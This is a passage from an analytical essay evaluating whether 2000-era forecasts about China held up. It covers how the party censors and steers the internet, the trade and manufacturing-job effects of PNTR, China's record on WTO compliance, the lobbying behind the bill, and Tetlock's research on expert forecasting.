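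Censors deleted about 13 percent of posts, most of them within a day. Much of the work was manual, and the forecasters had underestimated how many people a government could put to work reading posts. A large site might employ up to 1,000 censors, and the government had an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors.

Surprisingly, the political sensitivity of a topic hardly predicted what the censors removed. King and colleagues had sorted the topics in advance, and the censors deleted 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive ones, against 16 or 17 percent on the others. What mattered was whether a subject might bring people together outside the government's control. King and colleagues found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, identified the event behind each, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted at other times:

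| Event behind the burst | Average change in the share of posts deleted |
|---|---|
| Protest or other possible collective action | Up 27 percentage points |
| Government policy | Down 1 point |
| Other news | Down 4 points |

During protests, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation caused panic buying in Zhejiang province. The rumor was not political, but censors deleted many of the posts about it. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies often stayed online. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's theory that rulers can restrict what opponents need to coordinate while leaving much else alone.

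The software could not collect posts that people decided not to write or that automatic filters blocked before publication, and these may well have been the most critical ones. The data also come from 2011, before Xi took power and the authorities began giving bloggers heavier sentences. Other scholars think the party removes whatever threatens its legitimacy. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a journal article on Chinese censorship, describes this disagreement.

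Censors can limit the spread of posts about protests without deleting every copy. Suppose 1,000 people read a call to protest, and each passes it on to an average of 1.5 new readers. After ten rounds of sharing, about 171,000 people have seen it. If censors remove half the copies before anyone reads them, each reader brings in an average of only 0.75 new ones, and the total never reaches 4,000. Real messages spread less evenly, and one popular account can reach a million people at once, so it matters that the censors act within hours.

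The government also adds posts of its own. In a second study, published in 2017, King, Pan and Roberts used leaked e-mails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province, to identify nearly 44,000 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary users. The posts almost never argued with the party's critics, contrary to what observers had assumed. They praised China and its revolutionary heroes, often in bursts when unrest seemed likely, apparently to change the subject. King and colleagues estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. That total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from one district, but the finding about distraction is based directly on the posts.

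### What students did with an open internet

The forecast also assumed that people who could read uncensored news would do so. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this in an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave randomly chosen students 18 months of free access to a tool for getting around the firewall. For four months, they also gave some of these students incentives to visit blocked Western news sites. The control group had the ordinary censored internet.

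Free access alone changed little, so cost was not the obstacle. Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Fear probably was not the main obstacle either, because the students who received encouragement kept reading foreign news after the incentives ended. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how valuable the news would be. They trusted it more after reading it for a while, and about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access after the experiment.

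The reading changed what these students thought. They knew more about events that Chinese media had censored, expected slower economic growth, trusted the government less and were more likely to want changes in Chinese institutions. When all the students are ranked on these measures together, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. More of them planned to attend graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

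The optimists were right that uncensored news can make people more critical of their government, but people did not seek it out unprompted and then press for reform, as the optimists had expected. The news also did not spread far. When one student was reading foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Using these figures in a simple model, Chen and Yang estimated that the censorship system would survive even if many more students had free access, but that if all of them were also encouraged to read the news, enough would do so to inform the whole student population.

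Beijing university students are not typical of China, though they are probably more curious about foreign news than most people. The model also holds the government's behavior fixed, but a government that saw a million students reading The New York Times would probably intervene.

Some users do seek out censored information when the government blocks a site they already enjoy. Chen and Yang cite a study of the sudden block on Instagram in September 2014. Many Chinese users obtained tools to get around the firewall so they could keep using Instagram, then visited other blocked sites for the first time, including political news. The party is therefore probably safer if people never get used to a foreign site than if it blocks one they like.

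### What the optimists got right

Optimists correctly predicted that the internet would become cheap and that the party would not shut it down. China had about 34 million internet users in January 2002 and more than 1.1 billion by 2025.

The forecasters were also right that the internet would expose abuses. Premier Zhu Rongji apologized for the 2001 Jiangxi school explosion in large part because internet users contradicted the official story. Censors deleted many of their comments and closed chat rooms, but enough posts survived to turn a local disaster into a national scandal. Beijing has reasons to allow some of this, since it can learn from online complaints which local officials are causing trouble and where a protest might start. Exposure can therefore improve local government while helping the central government stay in power.

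The internet also helped people organize, though seldom for long. The China Democracy Party used e-mail to grow from 12 to 200 members in 1998, according to its founders, before the government arrested its leading members. Falun Gong organized a large protest in Beijing in April 1999, partly online, and the authorities then set out to destroy the movement inside China. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, videos and messages spread faster than the censors could remove them. Crowds in several cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules, and some called for Xi to step down. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks, although the outbreak was already getting out of control, and police tracked down many of the protesters. A forecast that the internet would produce sudden protests and occasional concessions would have been largely accurate.

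### Control in 2025 and 2026

Kalathil and Boas thought control might become harder as the number of users grew. So far the government has kept up, and it is still adding rules. In July 2025 it introduced a national online identity number, which is officially voluntary. People can get one with an identity document and a face scan, then use it to log in to different services. Private companies would see less personal information, but the state would have a single identifier for a person across many sites. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the fines companies can face. Software, including AI, now does more of the reading that King and colleagues found people doing by hand.

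Local governments have also begun to build their own filters. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind a Wall*, tested internet connections in Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people, and found that it was inspecting and blocking traffic as it left the province. At times Henan blocked ten times as many websites as the national firewall, but its system was cruder, and the researchers found simple ways around it. Chen and Yang's work with students showed, however, that such workarounds matter only to people who want to use them.

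## The forecasts for trade, jobs and WTO rules

Supporters of PNTR mainly promised economic gains, and we can check those promises more closely than the forecasts about freedom because we have trade statistics. The main economic estimate left out how companies would respond to the law, much as the political forecasts mostly left out how the Chinese government would respond to trade and the internet.

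### What the Trade Commission estimated

In December 1998 the U.S. Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, asked the U.S. International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to estimate how China's entry into the WTO would affect the American economy. The commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) used a computable general equilibrium model, which represents whole economies as linked markets and calculates where prices, production and trade settle after a policy changes. The staff applied the tariff cuts that China had offered in April 1999 to a model of the 1998 world economy and compared the result with the actual economy of that year.

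They estimated that the tariff cuts would make American exports to China 10.1 percent ($2.7 billion) higher and imports from China 6.9 percent ($4.4 billion) higher. American output would rise by less than 0.05 percent. The trade deficit with China would widen, because imports would grow by more dollars than exports. These were estimates of the one-off effect of the tariff cuts, not forecasts of how much the two countries would trade in a later year.

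Some officials were more optimistic. In November 1999 Kenneth Lieberthal, the senior director for Asia at the National Security Council, said in a television interview that the agreement would slow the deficit's growth and that "over time clearly it will shrink with this agreement". The Trade Commission had published its estimate of a wider deficit two months earlier. Robert Scott, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions, quoted Lieberthal in *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal*, a paper from early 2000.

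Official American figures show how trade in goods with China changed from 1999 to 2025. The 1999 figures are Scott's estimates from Census Bureau data. The 2001 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *What's the Difference?* (2019), the 2010 figures from the Census Bureau, the 2018 figures from SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Exports to China in 2025 Lowest Since 2009*, and the 2025 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026).

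| Year | Exports to China ($ billion) | Imports from China ($ billion) | Deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 13 | 81 | 68 |
| 2001 | 19 | 103 | 83 |
| 2010 | 92 | 365 | 273 |
| 2018 | 120 | 539 | 418 |
| 2025 | 106 | 308 | 202 |

Lieberthal gave no date, but 17 years after China joined the WTO the deficit was five times as large. It then shrank largely because the United States imposed new tariffs on Chinese goods, the opposite of the policy he was defending. He also claimed that the deficit would have grown even more without the agreement, which we cannot check from the trade figures alone.

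A trade deficit with one country is a crude measure, since the United States counts a phone assembled in China as wholly Chinese even if most of its parts came from elsewhere. The imbalance is much smaller in China's own figures, partly because they leave out goods that pass through Hong Kong, but it grew even faster, from about $28 billion in 2001 to more than $323 billion in 2018.

The promise of higher exports came true. Exports to China rose about sixfold between 2001 and 2018, slightly faster than imports in percentage terms, and the trade deficit still widened. The Commission had expected this pattern, but nobody in the government had prepared for how much imports would grow.

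### The tariff threat that the model left out

The Commission's staff wrote that accession required the United States to end its quotas on textiles and clothing, which they modeled separately, but not to change its tariffs. This was legally correct, but until 2001 China's low rates depended on yearly renewal, and the House voted to revoke them in 1990, 1991 and 1992. The Senate did not go along, so the tariffs never rose.

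The threat of higher tariffs can deter investment even if they never take effect. Suppose a company in 2000 could build a factory in China for $10 million and save $3 million a year by making its goods there. If low tariffs were guaranteed, the factory would pay for itself within four years. But if there were a 10 percent chance each year that Congress would revoke the low rates, and the higher tariffs would wipe out the savings, the chance of getting through four years without revocation would be 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. The company would have about a one in three chance of losing money, and it might well decide to wait. PNTR removed this risk without changing the tariffs on Chinese goods.

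Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, measured the effect on jobs. In 1999 the ordinary tariff averaged 4 percent and the rate that would have replaced it averaged 37 percent, but the gap varied widely by industry. Pierce and Schott reasoned that if the threat of the higher rate had mattered, the industries with the largest gaps should have lost the most jobs after Congress removed that threat.

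Employment fell about 8 percent further in an industry with a gap of 40 percentage points than in one with a gap of 23. The size of the gap was not significantly related to employment before 2001, which makes it less likely that these industries were already declining. In the European Union, which had given China the equivalent of PNTR in 1980, industries with large gaps in the United States did not lose more jobs than others. Pierce and Schott also controlled for other possible causes, such as China's own tariff cuts, the end of the clothing quotas and the collapse of the technology boom. But their method compares industries with one another, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all the lost jobs resulted from the law.

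*Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimated that removing the threat raised China's exports to the United States by about 38 percent, roughly a third of their growth between 2000 and 2005. The Commission had estimated that China's tariff cuts would raise those exports by 6.9 percent, so the change it left out had more than five times the estimated effect of the tariff cuts. Removing the threat raised exports only in industries where exporters face large up-front costs, as we would expect if companies had been putting off investment.

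This estimate depends on Handley and Limão's model, and it leaves about two-thirds of the growth to other causes, including China's domestic reforms. But it suggests that the Commission underestimated the agreement's benefits as well as its costs. Handley and Limão calculated that lower prices were worth as much to American consumers as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

The Commission had reason to expect this, because American companies had complained about the yearly renewal for years. In a 1994 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, they called it the most important issue in trade with China. A representative of the toymaker Mattel told Congress that losing the low rates was unlikely but would be catastrophic, since the tariff on toys would rise to 70 percent. Business groups used this uncertainty as an argument for PNTR. Anyone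 who accepted their argument should also have expected companies to move production to China once the uncertainty ended. Between October 2000 and April 2001, more than eighty companies announced such moves, according to a commission that Congress had created to track the law's effects.

The Trade Representative's request partly explains the omission, since it directed the Commission to look at China's trade barriers and the textile quotas. The staff did better with the quotas. They estimated that ending the quotas would raise China's share of American clothing imports by about 18 percentage points, to more than 30 percent by 2010. The actual share was close to 40 percent.

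### The China shock

The best-known estimates of how much Chinese imports hurt American workers come from the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. In 2013 they divided the country into commuting zones, areas where people live and work, and estimated how much Chinese competition each zone faced. If a zone had 4 percent of the country's furniture workers, they assigned it 4 percent of the growth in furniture imports from China. They added up these amounts for all manufacturing industries and divided the total by the zone's number of workers. To separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in American demand, they looked at China's sales to other rich countries over the same period.

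*You Autor Know* (2025), a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, summarizes their results. The share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by a further 0.6 percentage points for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Imports rose by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, which implies a loss of 1.1 points, or about two million jobs, if the result holds for the whole country. They reduced the estimate to 982,000 by counting only the imports that came from China's growing capacity. In a 2016 paper with two colleagues, they estimated a loss of about 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

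Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, attribute the loss of 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to trade with China, but also put its share of the total decline at about a quarter. These figures do not seem to match, because manufacturing employment fell by about 20 percent from a little under 18 million, and a quarter of that decline is less than a million jobs. The larger estimate appears to count all the growth in Chinese imports, and the smaller one only the growth caused by changes in China.

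The 2025 essay followed the affected areas and workers through 2019, and found that the areas recovered but the workers mostly did not. By 2013 the areas had gained as many jobs in fields such as health care, retail and education as they had lost in factories, though many of the new jobs paid less. Immigrants, college graduates and people who had been too young to work in 2000 took many of the new jobs. The original factory workers rarely changed fields, and they became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere.

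Critics accept that some areas suffered more than others, but dispute the national total. Comparing areas cannot detect an effect that they all share, so if cheap Chinese parts helped manufacturers everywhere to hire, the method would miss those jobs. AEI also lists several studies that corrected technical problems in the 2013 paper and found effects at least 50 percent smaller. One, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that new jobs outside manufacturing more than made up for the losses, even within the affected areas.

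*Testing the “China Shock”* (Lincicome 2020), a Cato Institute paper, collects similar results. In one model, China accounts for only 15 percent of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or about half a million jobs. Another study estimates that consumers gained $202 billion from lower prices, more than $100,000 for each job lost. Lincicome also argues that without China, Americans would have bought the same goods from other poor countries. He quotes Phil Levy, an economist in George W. Bush's White House, who heard importers say they would switch to Vietnam, India or Brazil if the government put tariffs on their Chinese goods.

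Recent trade data support Lincicome on this point. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025, under new tariffs, American imports from China fell by 29.7 percent while total imports rose by 4.6 percent. It lists Mexico and Taiwan among the countries that sold more of the goods China sold less of. But other countries had many more factories ready to replace Chinese production in 2025 than in 2001. Pierce and Schott's findings also count against his argument. If Chinese goods had only replaced other imports, the industries with the largest tariff gaps should not have lost so many more American jobs than the rest after 2001.

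There is strong evidence that many workers lost their jobs because of Chinese competition and that the damage lasted. The evidence on the national total is much weaker, and it could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred thousand to two million jobs. In *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018) found support for both trade and technology as causes and stressed how hard it is to estimate the contribution of each.

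The 1999 model could not have predicted how long the damage would last, because models of this kind assume that workers who lose their jobs find new ones. The Commission's staff correctly named footwear and clothing among the industries that would shrink, but did not estimate what would happen to their workers. In Planet Money's *Why economists got free trade with China so wrong*, Autor explains that economists were used to trade among rich countries, which might exchange jet engines for champagne, and where few workers competed with much lower-paid workers abroad. He adds that many economists assumed displaced workers would move to other jobs or places without much difficulty.

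### A better forecast with the wrong reasons

Scott opposed PNTR and forecast that the deficit with China would reach $131 billion in 2010. He started from imports of $81 billion and exports of $13 billion in 1999, and let them grow every year at the Commission's rates of 6.9 and 10.1 percent:

81 × 1.069¹¹ − 13 × 1.101¹¹ = 168.8 − 37.5 ≈ 131

The deficit in 2010 was about $273 billion, so he was right about the direction, but his forecast was far too low. It was still much closer than Lieberthal's.

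But the Commission's figures were one-off changes, not yearly growth rates. Applying each once gives a deficit of about $72 billion, only $4 billion more than in 1999. Scott's mistake made his forecast more accurate, because trade was about to grow quickly every year for reasons outside the Commission's model. In an endnote, he called the projection an illustration and acknowledged that such long-term forecasts could not reliably predict trade.

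Scott also thought the true deficit might be larger than his projection, mainly because he expected China to follow the same path as Mexico. After the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, Mexico devalued its currency, which made its goods cheaper, and American companies built factories there to sell back to the United States. He wrote that China would "most likely" have a currency crisis and a devaluation too. Instead, China kept the yuan fixed against the dollar until 2005 and then let it rise by about a fifth over three years. Many economists thought the yuan was still too cheap, and a cheap currency did help Chinese exporters, but China didn't have the crisis Scott described.

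Scott was right about the factories, since Pierce and Schott found that foreign-owned companies in China accounted for some of the growth in exports to the United States after PNTR. But he expected new investment to follow a devaluation and the opening of China's service industries, and he did not mention the end of the tariff threat.

He forecast that trade with China would eliminate a net 817,000 American jobs by 2010, which is close to Autor, Dorn and Hanson's lower estimate for 2000 to 2007. He assumed that every $1 billion of exports creates 13,000 jobs and that every $1 billion of imports destroys as many. Applied to the actual deficit, that rule gives a loss of about 2.7 million jobs, more than any of the estimates above. He underestimated the deficit and overestimated how many jobs each extra dollar of it would eliminate, and the two errors partly canceled out.

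A forecaster can therefore score well for reasons that will not help with the next forecast. Rowen, by contrast, predicted China's growth well but was wrong about its effect on politics. To learn from either case, we need to check the steps of the argument as well as the result.

### Whether WTO rules bound the Chinese state

Scott also doubted that China would keep its promises. China had agreed to let in a fixed amount of foreign wheat each year at a low tariff. Scott cited a January 2000 report in a Hong Kong newspaper that China's chief negotiator, Long Yongtu, had called it a complete misunderstanding to expect all that wheat to enter the country, because Beijing had conceded only a "theoretical opportunity". In April 2019 a WTO panel ruled that the way China had run its quotas for wheat, rice and corn broke its promises.

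The WTO did rule on some of the Chinese government's decisions, as Clinton had predicted. By 2018 the United States had brought more than twenty complaints against China, and it won nearly all of those that reached a ruling. When China lost, it usually changed the measure at issue. In 2014, for example, the WTO ruled against its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and within a year China had dropped the quotas and export taxes. China also cut its average tariff from about 15 percent in 2001 to about 10 percent by 2005.

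China could obey a ruling, though, without giving up the underlying policy. In 2012 a WTO panel found that China was discriminating against foreign payment card companies, but China did not let an American company process domestic card payments until 2020. China is again restricting rare earth exports, now through export controls, and the Congressional Research Service reports that American pressure to ease them has had limited results.

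The larger problem was that WTO disputes work best against written rules such as tariffs and quotas, and much of the Chinese state's influence over trade is informal. The government can steer purchases through state companies, lending, procurement and approvals, often without publishing an order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government still controls or influences the purchase, financing and price of the main American exports to China, including aircraft, semiconductors and farm products. In strategic industries, it has also required foreign firms to form joint ventures and hand over technology, although the 1999 agreement was supposed to prevent this.

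This weakness was visible at the time. The U.S. International Trade Commission expected American companies to benefit from clearer rules and better protection of technology, but noted that this assumed most decisions would follow China's published rules. It also warned that the WTO had done little to enforce its rules on state trading companies. The Commission listed these caveats in its tables, but people who cited the 10.1 percent figure rarely repeated them.

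In 2018, the U.S. Trade Representative concluded that the United States had erred in backing China's entry into the WTO on terms that failed to produce an open, market-oriented trade system. The administration was preparing to impose tariffs on China, so it had reason to describe the WTO's record as a failure. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that WTO rules changed many specific Chinese measures but did not make the party give up its control of the economy.

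The United States has not always accepted being bound by WTO rules either. From 2017 it blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American tariffs on China broke the rules, but the United States kept the tariffs.

Some of PNTR's supporters also expected the habit of following trade rules to spread to the rest of Chinese law. That would have required the party to accept limits in areas where no foreign government could bring a case. In 2015, the year China lifted its export taxes on rare earths to comply with the WTO ruling, its police detained hundreds of human rights lawyers and activists.

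Congress is considering bills that would revoke PNTR. In February 2026 the Trade Commission began a new investigation to estimate how ending China's permanent status would affect the American economy.

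## Why confident forecasts went unchecked

Before Congress voted on PNTR, Przeworski and Limongi had questioned whether growth creates democracies, and Pearson had found that some of China's freest employees avoided politics. These doubts had little effect on the debate. Many of the people repeating the forecast were trying to win a House vote, and after they won it they had no reason to check the forecast.

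### The campaign for votes

On 1 February 2000 the White House set up a working group to help get the bill through Congress. GAO's *Federal Lobbying* (2000), which two Republican congressmen had requested, reports that 196 employees of five agencies contributed to the effort, though some gave it only a little of their time. The effort had cost at least $1.6 million by the House vote, mostly in salaries the government would have paid anyway. GAO found that one e-mail broke the limits on lobbying with public money, but considered the breach too minor to pursue.

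The e-mail is an example of how the campaign dealt with doubt. According to *Purchasing Power* (Woodall, Wallach and colleagues, 2000), activists had been handing out a newspaper article by an economist who thought American farmers might not gain from the bill. A member of the working group wrote to two farm-industry groups about the threat this posed and urged them to contact a particular member of Congress "ASAP". Woodall and colleagues wrote for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the bill, so their account is partisan, but GAO confirms that a member of the working group sent an e-mail that broke the rules.

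Clinton answered opponents of the trade agreement by explaining why they felt as they did. In *Remarks on Permanent Normal Trade Relations With China* (2000), a speech two weeks before the House vote, he said the agreement had become "like flypaper for the accumulated frustrations" people had about the world. He added that progressive Americans who opposed it were doing what China's state-industry bosses and conservative officers wanted, and that "virtually 100 percent" of Congress knew approving it was the right decision. In the House, 197 members voted no, including 138 from his own party. He may have been right about some of their motives, but people anxious about globalization could still be right that trade would not liberalize China.

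Supporters also relied on prominent endorsements. On the day of Clinton's speech, his trade representative, Barshefsky, told a Senate committee that every living former secretary of state and 47 governors backed the bill (*China's WTO Accession and Permanent Normal Trade Relations*, 2000). Woodall and colleagues report that the White House presented a letter from 148 economists as an endorsement of PNTR, although the letter supported only China's entry into the WTO.

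The political forecast was useful because many voters cared about human rights. Woodall and colleagues cite a Business Week/Harris poll from April 2000 in which 79 percent of Americans opposed PNTR without protections for human and labor rights. A president unable to promise such protections could still argue that trade would bring them.

James Mann, a journalist who reported from Beijing in the 1980s, thinks the forecast grew out of this need. In a 2018 Axios interview, *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed*, he recalls that the elder Bush first used "engagement" after Tiananmen to mean just keeping up contact with Chinese leaders. The word came to promise political change mostly under Clinton, who had to persuade Congress to renew China's trade status. Mann is guessing about Clinton's motive. The elder Bush's 1998 prediction, made when he had no bill to pass, suggests that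 some people believed the forecast.

### What business and labor stood to gain

In 1990 only a few dozen firms were lobbying for China's trade status, according to The Nation's *The New China Hands*. The coalition supporting it later grew to 800 members. The Washington Times (2000) reported that Beijing let American companies know it appreciated their lobbying. But the companies needed little encouragement, because they wanted access to a market of 1.2 billion people.

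Estimates of their spending vary because each covers different things. The main ones come from Stone's National Journal article *K Street Musters for the Middle Kingdom* (2000), Kahn's New York Times report *Last-Ditch Effort by 2 Sides to Win China Trade Vote* (2000), and Woodall and colleagues.

| What the figure covers | Business | Unions and allies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign for the bill, as expected in March 2000 | $10–15 million | Not given | Stone |
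| Advertising on the bill, late May 2000 | $8 million | About $2 million | Kahn |
| Advertising on the bill, March to May 2000 | At least $13.75 million | $2 million | Woodall and colleagues |
| Leading supporters' lobbying of Congress on all subjects, first half of 2000 | $31.2 million | Not given | Woodall and colleagues |
| All political donations, January 1999 to May 2000 | $68.2 million | $31 million | Woodall and colleagues |

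Woodall and colleagues added up their three business figures to get $113.1 million, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that total as the cost of the campaign, attributing the figure to the bill's opponents. But companies lobby and donate for many reasons, so most of that money cannot be tied to the China bill. Stone's range is a better estimate of the campaign's cost. Even by that estimate, supporters had several times as much advertising as their opponents.

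Some of the money promoted the political forecast. On 6 March 2000 the Business Roundtable (2000), a group of chief executives, began a $1.5 million television campaign that reached the districts of 106 members of Congress. In its script, the group invoked "our democratic values", accused "isolationists" of wanting to slam the door on China, and offered viewers a choice of "Isolation or engagement". But a no vote in Congress would have kept the yearly review and most of the trade. America Online, an internet company, organized a coalition for the bill, and one of its senior vice presidents told Stone that the internet would "help spur social reform" in China. A former congressman who ran an electronics trade group told Stone that the debate was "pure politics".

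About thirty lobbyists also paid $5,000 each to underwrite fundraisers for moderate Democrats, and the first event raised almost $37,000 for one congressman. The president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned members of Congress who "screw up this vote" not to look to him for money.

The bill's opponents had interests too. A forecast that trade would strengthen a dictatorship suited a steelworkers' union as much as a forecast of freedom suited America Online. Unions expected companies to move factories to China, and their officials told Kahn that the advertising was easily their largest commitment to a single bill. They warned lawmakers that local support for re-election depended on a no vote. A Minnesota congressman wanted protection for iron-ore workers, who stood to lose if imported steel displaced American steel.

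So interests cannot tell us which side was right. Business turned out to be right about exports, and the unions about factory jobs.

### Experts with clients in China

Several former officials who endorsed PNTR had business ties to China. According to Woodall and colleagues, the consulting firm of Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, charged clients $200,000 a year and had helped companies such as American Express enter the Chinese market. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, testified in favor of closer trade in April 2000 without mentioning his own consulting firm, which had arranged a meeting between an American insurer's chairman and the Chinese premier.

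We can only guess whether these ties changed anyone's opinion. Kissinger said that clients with business in China provided a very small share of his income. He had also favored better relations with Beijing since his secret trip there in 1971, eleven years before he founded the firm. Audiences needed to know about the ties to judge his advice, but the ties do not show that his advice was insincere.

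Scholars and journalists who specialize in China depend on the Chinese government for visas and interviews. The government has kept out Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, since the mid-1990s. That gave others a reason to be careful in public, though it doesn't mean they made forecasts they didn't believe. Mann also describes social pressure. After he published a skeptical book in 2007, a China specialist he had talked to amicably perhaps fifty times crossed the street to avoid him. But Mann thinks he was received coldly mainly because people disagreed with him.

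### How the skeptics were received

The foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan made one of the clearest early cases against the forecast in *What China Knows That We Don't* (1997). He argued that China's rulers had watched Mikhail Gorbachev lose the Soviet Union while trying to integrate it into the Western system, and would not make the same mistake. "Political reform need not follow inexorably from economic reform", he wrote, if the leaders saw the danger and were determined to avoid it. He expected unrestricted trade to give the regime more time. He also asked why Chinese leaders would cooperate with a policy whose supporters openly hoped it would bring them down.

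Kagan's own policy was open to similar objections. He wanted the United States to deny China normal tariffs and keep it out of the WTO until it behaved better, and he thought this pressure could lead Beijing to liberalize politically. He pointed out that the Soviet Union, Chile and South Africa had changed when other countries restricted trade with them. But Cuba was still a one-party state after more than thirty years of an American embargo. And if China's leaders were determined enough to resist the effects of trade, they could probably resist sanctions too. Because Kagan paired his forecast with a policy of containment, supporters of engagement could reject both, even though the forecast was much stronger than the policy.

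In Congress, opponents mostly argued that China did not deserve the status because of its record on labor, religion or security. Some directly disputed that trade would transform the dictatorship, but much of the debate did not address that forecast, because China could be undeserving whether or not trade would change it.

Chinese democrats were divided over the bill to grant China permanent normal trade relations. Martin Lee and Ren Wanding supported it. Harry Wu, who had spent 19 years in Chinese labor camps, opposed it, as did Wei Jingsheng, who had spent about 18 years in prison for his campaign for democracy. According to Woodall and colleagues, Honeywell tried to counter the moral authority of such exiles by flying in workers from its factory in China to praise their wages and conditions.

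The dissidents disagreed mainly about American influence. Clinton quoted Lee as warning that a no vote would leave the United States with "no influence on the human rights policies" of Beijing, while the exiles wanted to keep the yearly review to pressure Beijing. Someone could hold either view without believing that trade alone would liberalize China. Clinton cited Lee's support right after predicting that the internet would transform the country, which made Lee seem to endorse that prediction too.

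Mann set out the alternatives most clearly in *The China Fantasy* (2007). Sinocism's *Interview with James Mann on engagement and US-China relations* explains that he described a "soothing scenario" in which trade leads to democracy and an "upheaval scenario" in which China collapses. He also asked what would happen if China grew rich and powerful and a single party still repressed its opponents 25 or 30 years later.

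The scenario Mann asked about fits today's China well, but he did not assign it a probability, and the period it covers ends between 2032 and 2037. In 2018 he said that political change had never been "in the running", a stronger claim than listing its absence as one of three possibilities. His most useful criticism is that American officials took comfort in the belief that China would gradually open up, and so did not prepare for a China that became more tightly controlled.

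### Errors of judgment

People can be overconfident about a forecast even when they have no stake in it. In 2000 the most recent examples of political change, the fall of European communism between 1989 and 1991 and the new democracies in Taiwan and South Korea, were unusually encouraging. In *Decades of Being Wrong About China Should Teach Us Something* (Hoover Institution, 2019), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that analysts fitted China into these patterns because their training had taught them to look for patterns rather than exceptions.

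Looking for patterns was reasonable, and the larger problem was the choice of cases. Anyone who looked only at regimes that had fallen would miss the Communist parties that still ruled China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba in 2000. Singapore had become rich without becoming a democracy. Past collapses could also influence what China did next, because its leaders had studied the Soviet collapse as closely as anyone in Washington.

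The experts had also failed to foresee the events they were now generalizing from. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recalls that in the early 1980s American liberals feared Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviets towards a harsher regime, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither group expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's. Afterwards almost everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives decided that their own pressure had caused the reforms, which shows how people could treat a failed forecast as support for the theory behind it.

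Forecasts without dates were also hard to check. Clinton said in May 2000 that the number of Chinese internet users would "at some point" reach a critical mass and bring "a sea change". He gave a date only for American opinion, predicting that in ten years people would wonder why the vote had been a hard fight. Kagan also gave no date when he wrote in 1997 that Beijing would "almost certainly" crack down on Hong Kong's democrats. The decisive crackdown came in 2020.

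People on all sides also read repression as a sign that the regime was weak. Clinton saw weakness in internet censorship and Shambaugh saw it in the crackdown under Xi, while Kagan called the leaders who jailed dissidents "a nervous gang". The inference has some basis, since secure rulers may have less need to arrest people. But anyone who counts a crackdown as evidence that change is coming must also count the absence of one as evidence against it.

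Suppose a forecaster gives a regime a 40 percent chance of liberalizing within ten years, and expects a crackdown in 80 percent of cases where it liberalizes and 70 percent where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a crackdown should raise their estimate only to 43 percent, and no crackdown should lower it to 31 percent. Supporters of engagement instead counted both village elections and arrests as encouraging.

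### Tetlock's study of expert forecasts

Tetlock collected the best evidence on what happens when nobody scores experts. Over almost twenty years he asked economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to forecast events in politics and economics. According to Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes. For instance, a government might lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was.

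About 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Dan Gardner and Tetlock. Other accounts give 82,361 forecasts, probably because they count the three probabilities in each prediction separately. On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

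The experts' certainty was especially misleading. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Gardner, reports that about 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of their "sure things" did not. Treating each sure thing as a forecast of 100 percent gives an average Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

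The better forecasters differed from the rest in how they thought, while politics, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and often called things certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, changed direction as they reasoned, and said "maybe" more often. Foxes narrowly beat random guessing, and sometimes the simple rule, while hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

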